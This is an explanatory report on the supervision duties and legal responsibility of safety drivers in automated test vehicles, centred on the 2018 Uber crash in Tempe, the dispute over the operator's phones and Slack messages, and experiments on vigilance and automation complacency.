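# Attention duties and legal responsibility of people who supervise automated test vehicles

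## What test operators do and how their employers reach them on the road

Companies that test unfinished automated cars on public roads usually put a person in the driver's seat. This test operator (news reports tend to say "safety driver") watches the road while the car drives itself and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The operator may work for a contractor rather than for the company developing the car. For instance, test operators for the American robotaxi company Waymo work for the contractor Transdev, as Mogg (2026) reported in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

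Employers sometimes need to reach test operators during a shift, perhaps to change a route or ask about a fault. If the message arrives as text, the operator has to look away from the road to read it. If the car hits somebody at that moment, a court may have to divide responsibility among the operator, the employer who sent the message and the manufacturer whose software failed. The problem drew wide attention after March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking down.

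### Who has to watch the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual vocabulary. This engineering standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The duty to watch changes between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise", according to a one-page chart from SAE International (2021). At Level 3, the person must drive when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system never requires anyone to take over, though at Level 4 it works only under set conditions.

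These levels describe what designers want a system to do, not how well an unfinished version does it. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, Uber was aiming at Level 4 with its test cars in Arizona, yet its operators had to monitor the car the whole time. A test operator in a would-be Level 4 car therefore has much the same watching to do as the driver of a Level 2 car, but with software that everyone expects to fail now and then.

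A test operator is trained and paid to supervise a developmental automated driving system, meaning hardware and software being developed to do the whole driving task. The driver of a production car with partial automation must also supervise the car, but it is a finished product that the driver bought or borrowed. Both are supervisors as *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* uses the term, because they must notice for themselves that the car needs help and then step in.

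A remote assistant sits in an office and advises a car that has nobody at the wheel. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes remote assistance as guidance for a car that cannot work out what to do next, and remote driving as a person outside the car taking over the whole driving task. If a driverless car needs to pass an obstacle, an assistant sends it instructions and the car carries out the maneuver, whereas a remote driver would steer it past. At Waymo, the software sends the assistant a query, for example about an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site. The assistant answers after looking at live camera feeds, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected (Waymo, 2024). A company spokesman, in remarks that SoylentNews reposted, said the remote team is "not continuously monitoring" the cars. An assistant who stops to read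 a message may therefore keep a car waiting, but the car does not rely on the assistant to spot pedestrians.

Test operators can be hard to distinguish from remote staff and customers. Tesla told a US senator in 2026 that its remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. They are drivers while they do so. *Inside AV Safety*, from the outsourcing firm TaskUs, uses "safety operator" both for people on the road and for people in control centers. Tesla also pays operators to test its Full Self-Driving software while selling the public a version that requires driver supervision. Employees and customers may be supervising very similar software, but only employees have a manager who can message them about the test.

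### The operator's tasks

Uber's procedures at the time of the Tempe crash are unusually well documented, because the NTSB investigated them. Once the automated driving system was on, the operator had to:

- watch the road and the behavior of the software;
- keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal;
- note unusual events, on the road or in the software, using a tablet on the dashboard;
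- take control in an emergency to avoid a collision.

The hovering was meant to keep operators alert and save time when they had to act. Other companies' operators worked in a similar posture. In Futurism's *A Self-Driving Car's Human Operator Says He Takes Over*, a manager at the startup Drive.ai described keeping one hand on the wheel and a foot over the pedals.

A test operator looks for hazards, as any driver does, but also has to judge whether the car has detected them, usually only from how it moves. When a cyclist is ahead, for example, the operator has to judge whether the car is slowing or about to slow. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary guide from an industry group, divides the job into anticipating a failure and controlling the car during one. Operators spend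 most of a shift anticipating failures.

Uber's system alerted the operator before the car left its mapped route and when a sensor failed suddenly. But software that misreads a scene registers no fault, so it gives no warning. When the system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second and did not alert the operator during that second. Uber was worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to see the danger and act. It also expected operators to intervene in such cases only if a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified an object. This instruction is difficult to follow because operators must hold back when a cautious driver would already brake, and waiting to see whether the car will respond leaves them less distance to stop if it doesn't.

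Test operators also take notes, which is hard to reconcile with their other duties. Uber tried to keep this brief by having the tablet accept only notes that took one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds so that the operator could mark whether the situation had been hazardous. The fuller report to a supervisor waited until the operator had pulled over or finished the route. Even so, the NTSB pointed out that an operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium is stricter. It says safe operation is the test operator's "sole responsibility" while the system is driving, which, taken literally, rules out note-taking in the driver's seat. It also recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, with a clear division of labor between them.

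### Message channels

Employers can contact an operator in a moving car in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the operator has to look at something.

| Channel | What the test operator has to do | Eyes off the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard tablet | Read a prompt or banner, touch the screen | Yes |
| Text on a work phone | Find the phone, read, perhaps type | Yes |
| Messaging app that reads aloud | Listen | Only if the operator checks the screen |
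| Radio or hands-free call | Listen and speak | No |
| Second operator | Listen to a colleague | No |

The tablet sits near the operator's line of sight, but a phone can be anywhere. The operator in the Tempe crash told investigators that her company phone was on the passenger seat. Uber's tablet handled only events related to the automated driving system, but in other working vehicles the built-in display also shows messages. Komatsu's *Acknowledging and responding to messages*, a help page for one such display, describes banners that appear across the screen, which the driver answers by selecting a response. The acknowledgement tells the sender that the driver has seen and understood the message. A sender who gets no acknowledgement can therefore tell that the driver hasn't dealt with the message yet, and the driver knows this.

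Makers of messaging apps for ordinary commercial fleets have designed them to reduce this danger. Samsara's *Driver Messages* describes an app that uses a red mark to show that a message is waiting, but displays a warning instead of the message if the driver tries to open it while driving. Motive's *Driver App Messaging* describes an app that restricts messages whenever the vehicle is in motion and can read them aloud on some phones. A lock that depends on motion should work just as well when software is steering. However, it doesn't stop a manager from reaching the driver through a different app, since Motive's lock screen still displays notifications from other apps on Android phones.

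Operators also contact their supervisors to report faults and crashes. How well that works depends partly on how many operators each supervisor has. A former Tesla manager alleged in a lawsuit that he worked long on-call hours and was responsible for 38 test operators, when the company's own baseline was 15. Engadget reported the allegation in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*.

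Employers can also reach the test operator through a second operator, who sits in the passenger seat, reads whatever needs reading and says aloud whatever the test operator needs to know. When Uber still used pairs, the second operator used a laptop to follow the car's path and annotate events. At Kodiak, which develops automated trucks, the second person monitors the software and tells the driver the software's next planned action, as described in Kodiak AI's *Building a Safety Culture*. A colleague in the car can also see that the next junction looks busy and hold a message for half a minute, which an office dispatcher cannot do reliably.

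### Distraction, vigilance and takeover

Visual distraction is looking away from the road at something not needed for driving or supervising, regardless of who wanted the operator to look. A glance at a message from the boss is as much a visual distraction as a glance at a football score, although the law may treat the two very differently. Cognitive distraction is having one's mind on something else, which can happen even while looking straight ahead. Having messages read aloud removes most of the visual distraction but may leave much of the cognitive distraction, especially if the message is a question that takes some thought.

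The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch, and a break can be expected to help. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who has rarely seen it fail. Because complacency comes from experience with a system that works, not from time on watch, an operator can be complacent in the first minute of a shift. In its review of the research, the NTSB found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so supervision gets worse as the software improves. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also warns that operators must stay vigilant for longer stretches as the technology improves.

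A takeover is the moment a person resumes control from the automation. Researchers often study takeovers that begin with a warning from the car, called a take-over request. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, has published test-track experiments on how best to deliver one. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no warning, to the person's first steering or braking input. Test operators often get no warning, so their takeover time starts when the hazard appears. If a pedestrian steps out while the operator is reading and no warning sounds, the takeover time includes the time before the operator looks up.

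### The distance a glance costs

A mile is 5,280 feet and an hour is 3,600 seconds, so a car traveling at 45 mph, the top speed at which Uber tested around Tempe, covers

45 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600 = 66 feet per second.

A vehicle moving at 45 mph travels 132 feet during a two-second glance away from the road. During a five-second glance it travels 330 feet, which is more than the length of an American football field between the goal lines. At 25 mph, it travels about 183 feet in five seconds.

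Looking away from the road increases the distance an operator needs to stop the car. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Police found that the Uber car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 29.6 feet per second squared, on the road where it crashed. At that rate, braking from 45 mph takes roughly 74 feet. If we assume, for illustration, that an operator needs one second to see a hazard and hit the brake, an operator who is already looking at the road stops in about 140 feet. An operator who has just begun a five-second glance away from the road when the hazard appears needs about 470 feet.

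Most glances at a message do no harm, because nothing that needs the operator's response happens during them. An operator can read dozens of messages while the vehicle is moving and never get any sign that it was dangerous, which is part of why the habit is hard to break.

### Watching and replying

An operator cannot watch the road continuously and also reply promptly to written messages. Training may help the operator choose a better moment to look at a message or keep the glance short, but nobody is watching the road during that glance unless there is a second person in the car.

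How often employers expect prompt replies probably varies a great deal from one depot to another. The NTSB's list of Uber's four operator tasks includes no time limit for answering anyone. But employers may expect prompt replies without putting that in writing, and an operator who sees an unanswered message from a supervisor may feel bound to deal with it whatever the manual says.

The employer can avoid the conflict by communicating by voice, which still causes some cognitive distraction, or by letting messages wait until the car is parked. Reading them at a red light is less safe than it seems, because the software may start driving again before the operator has finished. The employer can also put a second person in the car, but this adds another wage and means the same number of staff can run fewer cars. Uber had a second person in its test cars until the autumn of 2017. It then gave both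 jobs to the test operator, explaining that the new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars.

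## The 2018 Tempe crash and the dispute over the operator's work phone

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the amount of methamphetamine in her blood strongly suggested that she was impaired.

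Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Police and federal investigators concluded that her personal phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was reading messages from Uber on a work phone. If they were right, Uber expected its test operator to watch the road and read messages at the same time. The surviving evidence casts some doubt on the investigators' conclusion but does not prove her lawyers' account.

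### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Test operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object | Looking down |
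| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
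| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The software therefore treated Herzberg as a series of new objects as she walked across the road, and did not predict that any of them would move into the car's path until the last moment. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them.

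The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. After a built-in one-second delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In this crash, Vasquez had a fifth of a second between the alert and the impact.

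The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, early enough that it might have prompted an operator to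 look up from a phone and brake.

Vasquez's last glance down was typical of the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly 11 of them, or 34 percent, looking toward the bottom of the center console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* gives the figure as 26 minutes, which cannot be right, since all her downward glances together totaled less than half that.

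The Tempe police measured a shorter part of the drive and found that the operator's eyes were off the road for a similar proportion of it, almost 7 of nearly 22 minutes, according to Courthouse News.

### How much time an attentive operator had

Mill Avenue curves before it reaches the crash site. Drivers on a curve tend not to look beyond their own side of the road, so the NTSB doubted that even an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg when the radar detected her. The agency started its calculation where the car came out of the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 243 feet away. Herzberg had just stepped into the lane to the car's left.

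The car was going about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. At that rate, it would have stopped in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB concluded that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

That is roughly what remains after subtracting the 2.1 seconds of braking from the 3.9 seconds available. But the subtraction is too strict, because a car that is braking covers less ground each second than one that isn't. Working from distance gives a longer margin. The NTSB did not publish this calculation, but it uses the NTSB's figures:

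- braking distance: 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet
- distance left before braking must begin: 243 − 70 = 173 feet
- time left before braking must begin: 173 ÷ 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds

Vasquez looked up about a second before impact, too late to stop the car. It was about 60 feet from Herzberg and would have needed about 66 feet to stop even if Vasquez had braked instantly.

Both the 1.9 seconds and the 2.7 seconds are measured from when the car left the curve, but an attentive driver might not have noticed a woman in dark clothes straight away. Four days after the crash, police drove the car slowly at night toward an officer standing near the median with a bicycle. The officer driving could see her from 637 feet away, but knew where to look. The detective leading the reconstruction cut the distance to 143 feet to allow for this and for differences between drivers. That figure comes from *Defendant’s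 Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, filed in 2021 by Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison. The motion asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, the panel of citizens that had decided there was enough evidence to charge Vasquez.

According to the lawyers, the detective calculated whether the car could have stopped from 143 feet away, using two reaction times. With a reaction time of half a second, the car stops about 40 feet short of Herzberg. With 1.25 seconds, the slow end of the range he took from published studies, it hits her at 12 mph. The lawyers accused him of telling the grand jury only that the car stops, while implying that he had used the slower reaction time. The arithmetic is correct for both, so if they describe his testimony fairly, this is a good criticism.

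It is a weaker defense of Vasquez, because even in the worse of the two results, an attentive driver hits Herzberg at 12 mph rather than 39. The detective also testified that Herzberg needed another foot and a half to clear the car, which would have taken about a third of a second at his estimate of her walking speed. If she had kept walking, fairly modest braking a few seconds earlier would have avoided the collision without bringing the car to a complete stop.

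Reaction time is the least certain part of the case. A person who has been supervising software for half an hour may react more slowly than one who has been driving, and the website Visual Expert criticized the police for ignoring that difference. The NTSB was more cautious than the police and found that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the force of the impact, which seems about right.

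### Uber's rules and staffing

Vasquez began her training as a second operator and switched to working alone on October 25, 2017, about five months before the crash, as Uber phased out the second operator role. The NTSB considered the second person a safeguard as well as a note-taker, because a colleague in the passenger seat might spot a hazard and their presence reminded the test operator to do the job properly. A colleague would very likely have said something to an operator who looked down 23 times in three minutes.

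Uber's written rules banned phone use and texting. Trainers went over the ban in an operator's first week, and it appeared in a policy booklet, but operators did not sign it or receive it as a separate document. Using a phone while operating a car was among the most serious offenses in Uber's disciplinary system, and the stated penalty was dismissal.

Enforcement was much looser. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, and Uber told investigators that managers checked the video at random, but conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a rule violation. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

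The 18 cases show that managers knew operators used their phones, but they do not show how common this was. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe alone, and it mostly checked operators who had already been reported. Others could probably keep using their phones for months. Because the cars no longer carried a second person, there was hardly anyone to report them.

Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier shifts resembled the last one, a manager could have discovered the problem by watching a few minutes of video, but the NTSB did not report what she did on those shifts.

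Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

A technical program manager at Uber made more damaging allegations in a recorded 48-minute call to a Tempe detective, which Kratter and Morrison summarized in their motion. He said he had warned his superiors about inattentive operators two years before the crash, that other operators had fallen asleep in test cars, and that Uber had moved to a single operator without an approved safety assessment. He also said the maker of the car's steering system had required an alert for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and that Uber had built the alert and then removed it. The lawyers wanted to shift blame to Uber, but their summary fits the NTSB's findings about missing safety plans and neglected video.

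The lawyers also said Uber had told operators the Volvo's emergency braking was always on. If so, operators had a reason to trust the car more than they should have. The NTSB confirmed the braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, but its report does not cover what operators believed about it.

### What "probable cause" means

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone." It said Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing while impaired and away from a crosswalk, and the Arizona transportation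 department's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and federal regulations say that its investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages over the same accident. In criminal law, "probable cause" has a different meaning from the NTSB's and refers to enough evidence to justify a charge. The grand jury that charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 found probable cause in the criminal sense, which is a much lower standard than the one for a guilty verdict.

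Critics have objected to the order in which the NTSB listed the causes. Visual Expert argued that the NTSB stressed how badly people supervise automation, then contradicted its own analysis by agreeing with the police that Vasquez caused the crash. This criticism has some merit, because the NTSB described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency." If most people would become distracted in the same job, blaming the crash on one person's distraction does little to prevent another.

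But an operator's inattention can be the immediate cause of a crash even when her employer should have foreseen it. The NTSB also described the 26.5-second glance as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction," which is hard to attribute entirely to complacency. Complacency explains why an operator stops scanning the road carefully, but it may not explain why someone would start a television show before setting off and watch it for the whole trip, if that is what Vasquez did.

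### Two phones

The case that she was watching *The Voice*, a singing contest, rests mainly on records from the streaming service Hulu. They show that her account streamed the program continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

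Footage from the camera facing Vasquez adds some support. About 15 minutes before the drive, it recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the center console, out of the camera's view. According to the police report, as quoted in Quartz's *The safety driver in the self driving Uber crash*, she kept looking toward her right knee and sometimes seemed to "show a smirk or laugh" as she did so. But she may have been laughing at something she heard, and the camera never showed the phone's screen.

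In her first account, Vasquez told the NTSB that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that she was attending to and interacting with the dashboard tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's records show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash and that it had displayed nothing that required her input. Police also cited the Hulu records to dispute her statement that she was not using her mobile devices, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018).

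In their 2021 motion, Kratter and Morrison accused the police of mixing up her two phones. Her work phone had a black case and her personal phone had a gold one. They said that the phone she put down by her right knee was the black one, and that a detective's report had recorded a black case. The data that police extracted from the phones showed the Hulu app only on the gold one, and Hulu's records matched that phone's model. They also said that the video shows her reaching toward the passenger seat for the gold phone after the crash, and that call records confirm she made her calls on it.

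They said she played the show's audio through the car's Bluetooth speakers and did not watch it. They attached a document that they said showed Uber allowed this. Kratter and Morrison (2022) went further in a letter to prosecutors the following June, *Demand For Dismissal*, writing that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows so that they would not become complacent.

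| Account | Work phone | Personal phone | What drew her eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez, to the NTSB | Passenger seat | In her purse | Dashboard tablet |
| NTSB | Not determined | Bottom of the center console | Personal phone, which was streaming a show |
| Kratter and Morrison | By her right knee | Passenger seat | Slack messages on the work phone |

Vasquez's first account conflicts with both later accounts. She did not mention a phone in the console, but the video shows her putting one there. She said her work phone was on the passenger seat, whereas the lawyers say it was on her knee. She may have been in shock, misremembered, or been afraid to admit using a phone because Uber could dismiss her for it. Whatever the reason, her first account is poor evidence for anyone's version.

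If the lawyers described the phones accurately, they had a strong argument that she was not watching Hulu, because the phone she was looking at was not playing it. The NTSB measured her glances itself but relied on streaming records that the police had obtained. It did not explain in its report how it established that the phone in the console was her personal one. The Tempe police stood by their investigation in a statement to Phoenix New Times and declined to comment on the lawyers' allegations.

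The prosecutors did not rebut the point about the phones either, at least in the reply that Kratter and Morrison quoted in their letter. They called it an "alternative account of the events" that Vasquez could present at trial, and argued that they did not have to present every such account to a grand jury. They may well be right about the procedure, but the quoted reply does not establish which phone was by her knee.

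### The evidence about Slack

Evidence that Vasquez was not watching Hulu would not show that she was reading messages from Uber. The black phone also had YouTube on it, so she might have been looking at that or something else.

Slack is a workplace messaging app with shared group channels. In their motion, Kratter and Morrison wrote that Uber required Vasquez to follow all the Slack messages between headquarters and the other operators on the road in real time. They said operators had to respond promptly or face a reprimand, and could lose their jobs for repeated lapses. In the 2022 letter, they again described a "constant stream of messages" that she had to monitor and might have to answer.

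Phoenix New Times reported the motion less strongly, writing that operators were allowed to have a work phone in the car and could use it to chat with the company on Slack. The lawyers had alleged an obligation from the start, so comparing that article with the 2022 letter could wrongly suggest that they had turned a permission into an obligation over the course of a year.

Some evidence supports the claim that the operator was looking at her work phone. Uber had issued her one, and her lawyers gave a specific reason for keeping it within sight of the driver's seat. A person following a busy message channel would be expected to glance down often, although a person half-watching a show might do so just as often. The claim also fits Uber's decision to remove the second operator, because the test operator then had to read any messages that person would have read, or leave them until later.

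The lawyers cited an Uber document to show that operators could listen to shows, but in their argument about Slack they cited no written rule requiring operators to monitor it and no message that arrived during the trip. In a footnote, they said they believed the 2018 version of the police's extraction software could not detect Slack messages. That would explain why the phone data contained no Slack messages, but it doesn't show that there were any.

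The lawyers' claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the footnote, they wrote that Slack was on both phones, but later in the same motion they wrote that it was only on the work phone. They said that operators had to respond promptly, and also that Uber had told them not to touch their phones while in the car. An operator working alone could follow both instructions only by pulling over and getting out to answer. Uber may have given its operators contradictory instructions, or the lawyers may have overstated what Uber required.

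The official record does little to settle the dispute. The NTSB's report lists the ban on phone use and texting without mentioning Slack or any exception for work messages. In the report's summary of her interview, Vasquez talks about the tablet but not about messages. If she had been reading her employer's messages when the car hit somebody, she would have had good reason to say so, but also a reason to keep quiet if she thought that any phone use would get her fired.

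The motion is an advocate's document and should be read as one. For instance, according to the motion, Vasquez completed 73 laps without ever encountering a jaywalker, but the NTSB wrote that she and other operators had told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalkers in test cars.

The lawyers also said Uber had told operators they could look away from the road for up to five seconds at a time to carry out their tasks. The NTSB's report does not mention this. If Uber did give that instruction, Vasquez's final glance was about as long as Uber permitted, though the 6.9-second and 26.5-second glances were longer.

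### What each version would change

If Vasquez was watching a show, she was entertaining herself in violation of a rule she had learned in training. Uber's main failing would then be poor supervision, because it banned phones and knew that operators used them anyway, but rarely checked. It could reasonably be criticized for trusting its operators too much, but it would not have asked them to look away from the road.

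If the operator was reading Slack because Uber required it, Uber helped to create the distraction. Watching more video and dismissing more operators would not have solved the problem, because a conscientious operator would have looked down too, perhaps more often than a careless one. The phone ban would have been misleading, because Uber was requiring the phone use it prohibited. The NTSB would also have been wrong to name her personal phone in the probable cause, and its criticism of Uber's safety culture would look too mild. A court comparing her with a reasonable operator would have to consider how that operator would respond to repeated messages from an employer.

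In an intermediate version, Uber allowed operators to read Slack but did not require it, which is close to how Phoenix New Times interpreted the motion. Both Vasquez and Uber would then bear considerable responsibility, Vasquez for choosing when to look and for how long, and Uber for tolerating a practice that was bound to take operators' eyes off the road.

The crash unfolded the same way under either version. The camera recorded her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, which left her about one second to react whether she had been reading or watching. The software failed to recognize a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second operator. A requirement to monitor Slack would not by itself excuse a 26.5-second look at a phone, since an operator can usually read a message in several shorter looks or leave it until the car has stopped.

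Uber's Slack records could have largely settled the dispute. They might have shown whether messages arrived during the last few minutes of the trip, whether Vasquez had answered messages while driving on earlier shifts, and whether supervisors complained when operators were slow to reply. But Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge before trial, so no jury heard either account, and no Uber manager had to testify at trial about what operators were supposed to do when a message arrived.

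## Experiments on staying attentive and taking back control

Even without a phone in the car, Rafaela Vasquez would have had to watch software drive the same loop repeatedly and notice the one time it failed. Psychologists and carmakers have run experiments on how attentive people stay when they have nothing else to do, and how quickly they take over. People do better when supervising is their only task, but they still miss hazards, and some watch a hazard approach without acting.

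### Why reliable systems get less attention

The classic experiment on automation complacency, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, comes from aviation. Participants did several cockpit-like tasks at once while automation handled one of them and sometimes failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures.

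When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. This supports the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's view that safe operation should be the test operator's only responsibility.

People who are also doing a manual task check automation less often, because the manual task soon goes wrong if they neglect it, while they learn nothing new from checking a system that is working. Failures therefore go unnoticed for longer. Someone who checks every ten seconds will notice a failure five seconds late on average, even if every check is perfect.

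Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Giving attention to the task that seems to need it is sensible nearly all the time, so complacency in this sense is not laziness. A work message competes for attention in this way because the sender will notice if nobody answers it, while the road usually looks fine.

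### Detecting hazards over a 40-minute drive

Driving experiments suggest that a test operator's job is not easy even with no messages to read, although the 1993 result might suggest otherwise. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) put people in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and asked them only to watch for roadway hazards. The detection rate fell steeply as the drive went on, and reactions slowed. Participants also rated the task as demanding and stressful, contrary to the common idea that supervising a car is restful.

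The researchers then ran a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students aged about 20. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight road in fog, passing other cars that had stopped at intersections. About one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out 1.25 feet into the participant's lane, and the automation could not detect these. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they spotted one. Each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second.

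Participants caught more of the dangerous cars in the first ten minutes than in any later ten-minute period. The gap was at least 0.45 standard deviations, close to what psychologists call a medium effect. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers were failing to stay alert and that this "gets worse as time passes." In the follow-up, though, detection fell between the first and second periods, with no clear decline after that.

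False alarms also fell, so the decline may be partly because participants became more reluctant to press the button. This hardly matters for road safety, since a hazard that a driver sees and ignores is as dangerous as one the driver never sees.

The result probably differs from the 1993 one because of how hard the watching was. Participants in the follow-up had to judge a car every two or four seconds from a brief glimpse in fog. They missed more hazards at the faster rate and when they could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. The researchers took this as evidence of overload, in which sustained watching uses up attention faster than the brain can replenish it.

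Other researchers blame underload. McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue in *Underload on the Road* that drivers become less vigilant during highway driving with partial automation because it is monotonous and leaves them very little to do. The disagreement matters to employers because the remedies conflict. An employer should take tasks away from overloaded operators, but giving underloaded operators something extra to do may help, provided it keeps their attention on the road.

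The follow-up supports the overload explanation but does not settle the question for test operators. Even its slower condition required a judgment every four seconds, far more often than an operator has to make one on a quiet suburban road at night. Both explanations may be partly right. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, researchers measured drivers' attention from electrical responses in the brain. Attention dropped early in automated driving, apparently because the task seemed undemanding. It also dropped after prolonged driving, with or without automation. A rest break would presumably help more with the later drop than with the early one.

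### Drivers who saw the hazard and did not act

All these experiments treat supervision mainly as a matter of attention. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested whether attention is enough. They recruited 106 of the company's employees to supervise a car on a test track. The car was a Volvo XC90, the model Uber used in Tempe.

The car followed another vehicle at about 43 mph and drove almost flawlessly for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved around a car-shaped balloon or a filled garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds before reaching it. The object had also been visible from a curve 14 seconds away. The researchers ran three experiments with increasing amounts of preparation.

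| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders during the drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | 6 steered away; the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | To look at the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | Half-hour class, with videos, on what the car could not detect | To look at the road; for half, also to hold the wheel | 16 hit the bag or the balloon car |

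In the first experiment, some drivers supervised badly even though the researchers had banned phones. Eleven of the 30 drivers took their eyes off the road, or closed them, for more than eight seconds at least once. One driver was asleep when the hazard appeared. The longest look away lasted 39.6 seconds, longer than Vasquez's longest glance in Tempe, and the driver was gazing at the center of the steering wheel.

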